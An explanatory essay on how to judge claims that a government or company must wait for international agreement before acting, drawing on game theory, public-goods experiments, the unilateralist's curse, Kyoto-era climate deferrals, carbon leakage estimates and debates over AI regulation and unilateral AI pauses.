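# Waiting for International Agreement as a Reason Not to Act: How to Judge the Claim and How to Prevent Its Abuse, with Cases from Climate, Fisheries, Finance and AI

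## Why governments and companies wait for one another

The British government intends to seek international agreement on safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a deferral like this, a government or company puts off a unilateral measure, meaning a rule or restraint it could adopt without agreement from others, on the ground that talks are pending. The talks may be a treaty negotiation, a regional process or an industry's effort to write a common standard.

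Governments and companies often wait for international agreement before acting on climate, fishing, banking and tax. Some of these delays are justified, and others are standing excuses for not acting. A legislator, regulator, board member or critic can usually tell which by asking whether the measure would work if taken alone, what harm the delay would do, whether the talks can end, and who is waiting for whom. These questions all rest on a simpler one, which is why a government that wants a result would wait for others to act first.

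### Free riding and leakage

Free riding is enjoying the benefit of others' efforts without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that people are tempted to do this when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member loses more by contributing than the contribution returns to them, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. Each member then does better by not contributing, whether or not the others contribute. If everyone reasons this way, nobody produces the good. David Hume described the problem in 1739–40, using the example of a thousand neighbours who try to drain a meadow together, where "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". Two neighbours can manage it, because each knows that the project fails if either drops out.

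Leakage is the share of a measure's effect that is lost because the harmful activity moves to, or grows among, those whom the measure does not bind. If a country closes factories that emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant and factories abroad then emit 30 tonnes more, leakage is 30 per cent. Leakage cancels part of the effect that the acting country has already paid for, whereas a free rider only fails to add to it. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont warned that an agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) needed very broad membership, or production would move to countries outside it (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). CFCs were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and they destroy the ozone layer.

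### Three situations

Whether these worries justify waiting depends on the payoffs. In the tables below, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a measure that costs the adopter 3 units. Each cell gives A's net gain, then B's.

Suppose there are two countries, and action by either one gives each of them 2 units of benefit. If both act, each receives 4 units and gives up 3 by acting.

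| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not act | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B acts, A gets 2 by staying out and 1 by joining in. If B does not act, A gets 0 by staying out and loses 1 by acting. So A stays out either way, B reasons the same, and both get 0 when they could have had 1 by acting together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Here "we must wait for the others" describes a real obstacle, but the claim is weaker than it sounds, because A would still rather stay out after B has acted. A government that promises to follow once others lead therefore has a reason to break its promise. Both countries need to be bound at once, for example by a penalty for staying out. In this table, any penalty above 1 is enough to make acting the better choice whatever the other country does.

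Now let each country's action bring 4 units to both countries, at the same cost of 3.

| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A does not act | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 1 if it acts, whatever B does. B can still free ride, and A may resent that, but A loses by holding back. Game theorists call this situation harmony, and in it the claim that A must wait is false. A might hold back for another reason, such as to press B to act too, but then A is bargaining, and should say so and count what it loses by holding back.

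In 1978 the United States, which accounted for nearly half of world CFC use, banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential spray cans without any treaty. American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 per cent at little cost, as Sunstein reports, while early attempts at international cooperation failed because the European Community rejected that kind of regulation. Europe then overtook the United States as the larger emitter. Supporters of the American ban could still reasonably think that its benefits exceeded its costs. The ban also gave American producers a reason to look for substitutes, which later made it cheaper for them to comply with a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Unilateral action was relatively easy in this case because people could give up spray cans without much trouble. European governments that thought the science speculative in effect expected smaller benefits from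 acting.

In the remaining situation, the benefit comes only if both act. For example, two neighbouring ports may want to keep unsafe ships away, but a ship that one port refuses will dock at the other. Acting costs each port 3 and brings it a benefit of 4 if both act, but no benefit if it acts alone.

| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A does not act | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

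In what the economist Amartya Sen called the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, joint action brings the same benefit as in the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody gains by staying out while the other acts. A therefore wants to act if B does and not otherwise. If A puts the chance that B will act at p, acting brings 4p − 3 on average, so A should act once p is above 75 per cent. A government in this position that says "We must wait for the others" is asking for assurance, which B can give by making a public commitment, accepting an inspection or promising to act on the same day. A government that asks honestly should be able to write down what assurance would be enough.

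Leakage can change which payoff table applies. If half the effect of a lone country's measure leaks away in the harmony game, acting alone brings a benefit of 2 at a cost of 3. Joint action still leaves each country with 5 after costs, so harmony has become an assurance game. A lone country still gains by acting if leakage is below 25 per cent. If the country that stays out also gains factories and jobs worth more than 3, it will prefer to stay out even when the other acts, and the two are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Saying that some activity will move abroad is therefore not enough to settle the matter, because the result depends on how much moves.

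### Telling the situations apart

The harmony and prisoner's dilemma tables follow a general rule. Suppose each player's action costs that player c and brings a benefit b to each of n players. If b is greater than c, each player should act even if the others do not. If b is smaller than c but n times b is greater, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. If n times b is also smaller than c, the action is not worth taking even if everyone takes it. So people who disagree about whether to wait often disagree about how bad the harm is.

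DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, considered the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes, and found 25 that could describe climate talks. Which one applies depends mainly on how severe governments think the risk is. If a government cares most about its lead over rivals, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it takes seriously the chance of a catastrophe that would outweigh any lead, its best outcome is for everyone to cut emissions, and the game becomes one of assurance. The 25 also include chicken, in which each side would act if it knew the other would not, but would much rather the other did. A country that waits in a game of chicken is trying to get another country to act instead.

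People who oppose pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, often make the same argument, that a state that stops will just fall behind. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer that racing is so dangerous even for the winner that the race is a trust dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same view with its own payoff table. The main question is whether a state could win the race safely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, leave that open and compare different assumptions. In their model two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of researchers. When the states give little weight to catastrophe, both race. When they give it more weight, they can end up in an assurance game, and when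 they give it more still, each pauses whatever the other does. Symmetrical tables miss another case, in which the leading state would rather pause but the one behind sees a chance to overtake and races. In that case the leader is right to say that it cannot rely on the other side, and reassurance from the state behind would be worth little.

Players who meet again can reward and punish each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may therefore have payoffs closer to those of a stag hunt, and that trust between AI companies makes their collective problems less severe.

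Researchers dispute how well free riding explains governments' climate policies. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed statistics, archives and interviews and judged the evidence for free riding weak relative to the theory's influence. They attribute climate politics to conflicts over who wins and loses. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, disagreed, partly over whether the theory predicts that countries will copy one another and do nothing without a treaty. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, not acting is a country's best choice whatever others do, so the model does not predict copying. Yet Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate actions rise together over time. Melnick argues that this happens because each country's efforts give others information about whether a green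 transition is worthwhile. If that is right, some governments that seem to be waiting for a deal are waiting to see how the policy turns out elsewhere, and a treaty would not give them the evidence they want.

### What people do when others go first

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people who say "I will if you will" mean it. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.4 tokens to the giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole, making the game a four-person prisoner's dilemma.

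Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table showing how much to give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then selected one member of each group whose table would count, while the ordinary contributions counted for the rest, so either decision could cost a student real money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

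Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30 per cent, were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Another six gave more as the others did, but only until the others gave about half their tokens, and then cut back. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues saw this as one reason why cooperation decays in repeated games, because if people give a little less than one another each time, contributions fall.

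When nobody else is contributing, a free rider and a conditional cooperator look much alike, since the free rider gives nothing and the conditional cooperator gives little or nothing. Their behaviour differs clearly only when others start to give. A government's inaction during prolonged talks is therefore poor evidence of its motives, and what it does after others have acted is much better evidence.

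Later studies have mostly found the same pattern among similar people. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and found the original results broadly stable. On average, 61 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators and 19 per cent were free riders, according to figures that *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit, 2025) takes from that review. *Measuring conditional cooperation* (Herrmann and Thöni, 2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland, though the other types were distributed differently.

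Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or online participants in rich countries. Allen and colleagues played a version of the game with 1,248 households in rural Mozambique, asking how much they would give to a real school meals programme if none, one, two or up to seven other households gave. Only 12 to 16 per cent were conditional cooperators, depending on the definition and on whether the gift was money or time. The largest group, 30 per cent for money and 35 per cent for time, gave less as more neighbours gave. Fewer than 2 per cent were free riders. The questions specified how many others gave but not how much, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier results. It may also be that people who badly want the programme to work step in when others do not, as in the games of harmony or chicken.

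A more basic objection is that many players do not understand the game. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) reports that contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, and that most players showed confusion about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers. Wang and colleagues replied that only 2.5 to 4 per cent of players misunderstood after a quiz they had to pass. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) answered that 74 per cent of players in one of those experiments still got another comprehension question wrong. The true share of conditional cooperators may well be lower than the headline figures, and nobody has shown that cabinets or company boards divide up as students do. The experiments support the more modest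 claim that sincere and insincere waiting both exist and look the same at the start.

In AI, much of the waiting is for the outcome of the AI summits, a series of international meetings of governments, companies and researchers that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. For example, a framework might require much stronger protection against theft of a model once it could help someone make a biological weapon.

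## Setting out the claim: what is waiting, for what, and on which ground

Sincere and insincere waiting look the same at the start, so anyone judging a deferral should first write it down in a form that can be checked against later events. This record should include the measure that the government or company is putting off, the talks it is waiting for, the ground it gives, the event that would end the wait, and what it is doing in the meantime. Politicians often announce deferrals in speeches and interviews that leave out some of these details.

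In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that Canada would not regulate AI alone because that would be a "waste of time". He spoke of "leakages" and said that the United States and China had no desire to accept any constraint, Global News reported. An earlier Canadian AI bill had died when the parliamentary session ended that January. Solomon was in no hurry to revive it, and the government did not want rules unique to Canada, according to The Logic. He also feared that other countries would "leapfrog" Canada, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. By September 2026 he was meeting foreign counterparts and "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

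| Entry | Canada's deferral |
|---|---|
| Measure | A general AI law to replace the bill that died in January 2025 |
| Talks | By implication, an agreement that includes the United States and China; by September 2026, also work with partner governments |
| Ground | A Canadian rule would leak, Canada would lose position, and a rule unique to Canada is undesirable |
| Event that ends the wait | None in these remarks |
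| Meanwhile | A bill on AI chatbots, introduced in June 2026 |

If the United States adopted a binding AI law and China did not, nobody could tell from these remarks whether Canada's wait was over. Solomon also gave three grounds for waiting, and each needs different evidence.

### Five grounds and what each requires

**"Our share is too small to matter."** *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) quotes the British politician Nigel Farage, who objected to closing smelters and refineries in a country that produces 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Fifty countries of that size would produce 90 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and each could raise the same objection. A tonne cut in a small country does as much for the climate as a tonne cut in a large one, but less of the benefit returns to the small country's own people. The ground therefore holds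 if a government counts only its own benefit, or if the measure does nothing below a certain scale, as with the two neighbouring ports.

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* that if governments counted only their own benefit, larger countries should set higher carbon prices, other things being equal. They found no support for this in carbon prices from 2020. Small countries can evidently have other reasons to act, though a comparison across countries cannot rule out that the size of a particular country's share influenced its government.

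In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer argues that unilateral AI regulation is ineffective because start-ups already widely use cheap Chinese models. That is a good objection to a rule that binds only domestic developers. A rule covering every model sold in the country would also apply to Chinese companies, although a government would struggle to enforce it on models that people download and run themselves.

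**"We would lose business or position."** For this to hold, the measure must slow the actor or raise its costs noticeably, rivals must carry on, and the loss must outweigh the harm the measure prevents. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China (Reuters, cited in Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). His argument has some force against a moratorium, because stopping work slows a company down, but much less against a duty to report accidents, which takes a few people's time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and adds that verification and limits on access depend on a regulatory system that deregulation removes. If that is right, a country that drops its rules while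 it waits for a treaty will find it harder to carry the treaty out.

Small countries can cite their small share as a reason to wait, and large ones can cite their position, so both wait. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who observed that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa.

**"Another body has the mandate, or the law prevents us from acting."** This is the easiest ground to check, because anyone who relies on it should be able to cite the provision. The provision must forbid the measure. European law, for example, once restricted what British ministers could do about foreign boats in protected waters. The other body must also have the power to act, and the waiting government should have asked it to act. Often the law blocks only part of a measure, and the government can still do the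 rest.

**"Acting now weakens our hand in the talks."** This claim holds only if the other side wants the measure enough to make a concession for it, and the actor is willing to adopt the measure in return. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. An American law on safety testing would leave that threat intact, but a unilateral American slowdown might weaken the US bargaining position, because it would give China something for which China might otherwise have made concessions.

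Some models of bargaining support the worry, but evidence on public opinion may count against it. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions, which tested whether a government's public pledge raises support for ambitious climate policy abroad. Only unconditional pledges raised support. The experiments measured public support, and negotiators may respond differently.

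**"One common rule is better than many."** A company pays more to meet twenty different national rules than to meet one. This justifies having no rule in the meantime only if the common rule is likely to be adopted and strong enough, and the cost of a temporary mismatch exceeds the harm done while everyone waits. Legislators can reduce that cost with an equivalence clause, under which the national rule stops applying once a common rule at least as strong is in force.

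### Signs of a reason and signs of an excuse

Even a well-chosen ground may be a pretext, and three signs help show whether it is. One is whether the actor names an end condition that outsiders could observe. "When the talks conclude" is a weak condition because talks can go on forever. A critic can check a condition such as "when three of the five largest producers have adopted the limit".

Another sign of whether an actor is a conditional cooperator or a free rider is whether it acted when others met an earlier condition or set a new one. Such a record is strong evidence, but many actors don't have one, and sometimes others met the condition only on paper.

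It also helps to check which parts of the measure need no other country's agreement. Canada did not wait for the United States or China before introducing Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more* (2026) quotes the campaigner Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details. The bill counts in the government's favour, because Canada can regulate chatbots that talk to Canadians without other countries' agreement. But it covers less than a general AI law would, so it does not show that waiting on the rest is justified.

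These signs help in judging whether to trust the speaker, but the ground still needs checking, because a government with bad motives can have a good ground and an honest one can be wrong about leakage.

Lamb and colleagues catalogued the arguments people use to delay climate policy while accepting that climate change is real. They drew up a list from their own experience, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They grouped the final 12 arguments by the question to which people making them answer no.

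| Question | Arguments for delay |
|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Individuals should change their habits; others emit more ("whataboutism"); others will take advantage if we lead (the "free rider" excuse) |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Technology will solve it; the fossil fuel industry is part of the solution; we are already leaders; voluntary measures are enough |
| Is action desirable, given the costs? | It will hurt the poor; it will destroy living standards; we must not go further than the public will accept |
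| Is it still possible? | Society cannot change that much; it is already too late |

Deferrals usually rely on the arguments in the top row. Lamb and colleagues say that these arguments address a real difficulty but too often make action depend on unrealistic conditions. The typology helps a critic recognise an argument quickly and know which question to ask next.

However, labelling an argument does not refute it. DuPont's warning that CFC production would move abroad fits the "free rider" excuse, but the problem was real, and the Montreal Protocol dealt with it by restricting CFC trade with countries outside the agreement. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that delay arguments often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. They did not measure how common or influential the arguments are. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) adds that supporters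 of climate action cause delay too, for example by rejecting smaller steps and insisting on transformational change. A campaigner who will accept only a global treaty can hold up a national law as effectively as an opponent can.

### The unilateralist's curse

The best argument for waiting applies even when nobody is free riding and everyone wants only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider such a group, in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each of five members has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it good and taking it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one member takes the step is 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41 per cent. With n members and an error rate of p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches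 certainty as the group grows.

The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If the five had followed a majority vote, the chance of harm would have been about 0.9 per cent, because at least three would have had to err together. These results assume that the members err independently. If all five relied on the same mistaken study, they would be hardly more dangerous than one.

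Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a member of such a group should be less willing to act alone than its own estimate suggests. Members can share their evidence, discount their own optimism or defer to a collective decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. The deferral had a stated purpose and end, and lasted less than a year.

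One objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured the leak. They accept that more conformity could make things worse where institutions already discourage independent action too much.

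The curse is worst when one actor's step affects everyone and nobody can reverse it, as when a dangerous technology is released. If one of five companies publishes a model that can help people make biological weapons, the restraint of the other four no longer matters. A safeguard is usually easier to contain and reverse. If one of five countries wrongly adopts a duty to report AI accidents, the others need not follow, the country can repeal it, and all five learn from the result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a benefit of acting alone: if one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, others are likely to adopt it. But some steps that might be called safeguards also affect everyone, such as a country spraying sulfate particles into the air to cool the planet, which would change the climate for all.

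The same arithmetic also counts against waiting for unanimity. Suppose a safeguard is good, each of five states has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it bad, and the treaty needs all five to ratify. The chance that at least one state blocks it is again 41 per cent, and with twenty states it is 88 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat such blocking as the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A government therefore applies the curse backwards if it cites it as a reason to postpone its own safety law until every state agrees.

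### Two hard examples

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They also now plan to move their own systems to safer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

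The companies were right to treat these two decisions differently. Either company could have published the methods to the whole world, and neither could have taken them back, so the unilateralist's curse applied and consultation made sense. Each company can replace its own encryption alone, and the safer standards already exist, so neither had a reason to wait.

Deciding whom to consult is harder. People in every country rely on this cryptography, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether everyone affected should have a say or only those able to act. The methods will also not stay secret indefinitely. According to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so holding back the methods mainly gives defenders time.

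The other example is a pause in AI development, which many AI companies say they cannot make alone. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, so the dispute is about what a company should do until one happens. Alexander wants to keep open another plan, which Vitalik (2026) summarises and opposes in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Safety-minded companies would widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

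Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander's case fails against a better kind of pause, in which one company stops its capability research on terms it sets itself, moves those staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if others do not follow. Such a pause is reversible, so the unilateralist's curse gives little reason to avoid it. The main risk is that the company permanently loses its lead, which depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the company was.

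The curse is a stronger objection to the last step of the plan that Alexander wants to keep open, in which one company or a few decide on everyone's behalf that a system is safe enough to release. A mistake there could be permanent, and the curse arises even when everyone means well. Irving also warns that a promise to pause if others do is harder to get from a company than it sounds, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. An end condition is useful only if people can agree on whether it has been met.

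### Four tests

Once a critic has written down the claim and identified its ground, four tests can show whether the wait is justified:

- **Does the measure work alone?** This checks claims about a small share, leakage and lost position by asking how much of the benefit would remain if nobody else acted.
- **What does the wait cost?** This compares the harm done during the delay, especially harm that nobody can undo, with what an agreement would add.
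- **Can the talks end?** This checks whether the body in charge has the power, the voting rules and a deadline that could produce a result.
- **Who waits for whom?** This checks whether the parties are waiting for one another in a circle, and whether anyone in it could move first.

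## Testing whether the measure works alone: national climate policy

Governments have argued for three decades about whether one country's emission cuts work without cuts elsewhere, and economists have tried to measure how much higher emissions abroad offset them. The argument shaped the Kyoto Protocol, a December 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 and set no limits for developing countries.

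### How the United States and Australia used the argument

In July 1997, while the talks were still going on, the US Senate voted 95–0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that put new limits on industrialised countries unless the agreement also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. Nor should the United States sign one that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". The senators called the exemption of developing countries "environmentally flawed" and expected those countries' emissions to overtake those of industrialised countries as early as 2015.

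Anyone could check the first condition by reading a treaty. The second had no threshold, so a later government could always say that a treaty did not meet it. Both conditions concerned signing treaties, and Congress remained free to limit emissions at home.

President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. In his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), he wrote that it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the American economy. He cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against the protocol, although the senators had voted before the protocol existed. That May, Byrd objected that the Senate had never voted on the protocol (Congressional Record, 2001). He agreed that the treaty fell short of the resolution's conditions, but he wanted American negotiators to return with better proposals and thought that developing countries' first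 commitments could be modest. Byrd treated the condition as a bargaining position, while Bush treated it as a reason to leave. When 178 countries agreed that summer on how to carry out the protocol, Byrd took this as proof that the rest of the world would not wait for the United States (Byrd, *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response*, 2001).

In his letter, Bush also refused to require power plants to cut carbon dioxide, arguing that electricity prices would rise, power generation would shift from coal to gas, and the science was incomplete. All three reasons would still have applied if China and India had accepted limits.

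The Canberra Times reported from cabinet records that in 2000 Australia's cabinet also decided not to start a compulsory emissions trading scheme until the country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol and an international trading scheme existed. In an emissions trading scheme, the government caps total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The industry minister, Nick Minchin, wanted to reassure investors in liquefied natural gas. The Treasury advised that a domestic scheme would be among the cheapest ways to meet Australia's commitments whether or not an international one existed, and the government's own greenhouse agency said it would be unwise to limit the government's options. The cabinet adopted the two conditions anyway, and two years later it decided not to ratify, so its own decision kept one of them from being met.

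Australia's reason for not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 was the risk of "burdening its emissions-intensive trade-exposed industries with costs not faced by competitors" (quoted in The New Daily's *Cabinet papers*, 2023). Prime Minister John Howard told parliament that ratifying without the United States and developing countries "would cost us jobs and damage our industry" and would help dirty industries move abroad (Scoop's *Australian Hansard*, 2002). He had repeatedly said that he would not endorse the treaty unless the United States did (Associated Press' *Howard explains opposition to climate pact*).

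Yet, as the National Archives of Australia's *The 2002 Cabinet papers in context* explains, Australia had negotiated a target that let its emissions rise to 8 per cent above their 1990 level, and a one-off fall in land clearing had already put it in a strong position to meet it. Officials expected emissions to reach 11 per cent above the 1990 level if policy did not change, and the cabinet noted that the overall costs "could be low". Emissions ended up 4 per cent above the 1990 level. Howard's reason may have been sound for some exporters, but it was a poor argument against a target that Australia was expected to miss by only 3 points without new policy.

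In his last year in office, Howard still argued that perhaps two-thirds of emissions would come from countries outside the agreement by 2030, the NZ Herald reported. Rudd (2007), in *Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol*, announced ratification as the new Labor government's first official act. The change of government ended the wait, although neither of Howard's objections had been met: the United States was still outside the protocol and developing countries still had no emissions limits. Rudd also promised a national emissions trading scheme by 2010, but he postponed it that April, citing the opposition's refusal to support it and slow progress abroad.

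### Counting what remains

The test can be written as a formula:

net effect = own cut × (1 − leakage)

Both terms compare emissions with what would have happened without the policy. If a country that produces 1 per cent of the world's emissions halves them, and leakage is 14 per cent, its own cut is 0.5 per cent of the world total and the net cut is 0.43 per cent (0.5 × 0.86). Leakage would have to reach 100 per cent to cancel the cut entirely.

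Comparing a measure with what would have happened without it matters because people often confuse a measure that works with one that solves the problem. Hagel told the Senate that a treaty exempting some of the largest emitters had "no chance of being effective" (Congressional Record). He was right that the exempted countries' emissions would grow, and China's overtook America's within a few years. But world emissions can rise and still be lower than they would have been without the treaty.

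Even the largest emitter can make the same mistake and point to everyone else's emissions. In June 2001 Bush (2001) said that the United States produced almost 20 per cent of man-made greenhouse gases, more than any other country, and that the rest of the world produced 80 per cent. If the United States had cut its emissions by a tenth with 14 per cent leakage, world emissions would have fallen by about 1.7 per cent, four times the fall from the small country halving its emissions.

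A government that counts only its own citizens' benefit can tolerate less leakage. If a cut would bring its citizens a benefit b without leakage and costs them c, acting alone is worthwhile only when b × (1 − leakage) is greater than c, which means leakage must be below 1 − c/b. This rule gives the 25 per cent limit in the harmony game. A government whose costs are nearly as large as its own benefit can therefore have a real objection to acting alone even at leakage rates that would hardly matter to the climate.

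### What the leakage estimates show

Emissions leak in two main ways. A carbon price makes steel or cement more expensive to produce, so buyers turn to foreign suppliers, and over time companies build their new plants abroad. A country that burns less coal and oil also lowers the world price of these fuels, and other countries then burn more. But cleaner technology developed under a carbon price can also spread to countries without one and lower their emissions.

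Many estimates come from models that economists run before a policy starts, simulating the world economy with and without it and comparing emissions. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 such studies. Most of the leakage estimates fell between 5 and 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent. Leakage shrinks as more countries take part, because production has fewer places to move to. For a 20 per cent cut in emissions, their pooled results predict leakage of about 17 per cent if Europe acts alone, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 27 per cent, and 10 per cent if most industrialised countries and China act together. About half of the variation between the estimates remains unexplained.

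*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found a higher mean leakage rate of 27 per cent across 25 modelling studies, with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent. Its sample has more models that cover only energy or heavy industry, where leakage is likely to be high. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower. With 27 per cent leakage, the country that halves its 1 per cent share still cuts world emissions by 0.37 per cent.

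Economists can also look at what happened after a policy began. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect of emissions trading. This result is only partly reassuring, because most studies of the European Union's carbon market cover its early phases, when the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits. They are weak evidence of what a full carbon price would do. Four studies of investment also found a significant shift away from regions with trading schemes, which may take years to affect trade. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, however, companies under the local schemes also cut emissions at sites that the schemes did not cover.

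Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that models usually give higher leakage rates than studies of past policies. Model results depend on assumptions about how readily buyers switch to foreign goods. Studies of past policies struggle to separate the effects of a carbon price from those of recessions, energy prices and other policies, and they cannot capture leakage across the whole economy.

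*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) uses trade data for 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 per cent, but the mean was 14 per cent because a minority of country and sector pairs had very high rates. Small open economies and sectors such as basic metals had the highest rates. Carbon taxes and trading schemes raised both the volume of imports and the emissions needed to make them, while support for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner.

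So a government that cites an average leakage rate has said little about any particular measure. American states trade electricity, so a power plant across the border can easily replace one at home, and Chen and colleagues cite a modelled leakage rate of 45 per cent for California's scheme. They also cite research suggesting that when American power plants switched from coal to gas, rising coal exports and gas production could have pushed total leakage above 100 per cent, in which case the switch would have raised world emissions.

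### What a border charge changes

A government can reduce leakage without waiting for a treaty by charging importers for the emissions from producing their goods. The EU has done this for some carbon-intensive goods since January 2026 (*Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*). The charge covers iron, steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen (Bloomberg Tax's *Carbon Border Tax Reduces Global Emissions, Leakage, Says OECD*, 2025).

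Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and an EU permit to emit one tonne costs €80. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the producer has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer owes €120. A foreign government can therefore collect some or all of this money itself by introducing a carbon price. The EU is phasing in the charge while it withdraws free permits from its own producers, and plans to finish in 2034, so the first year's results will be limited evidence of how the full scheme works.

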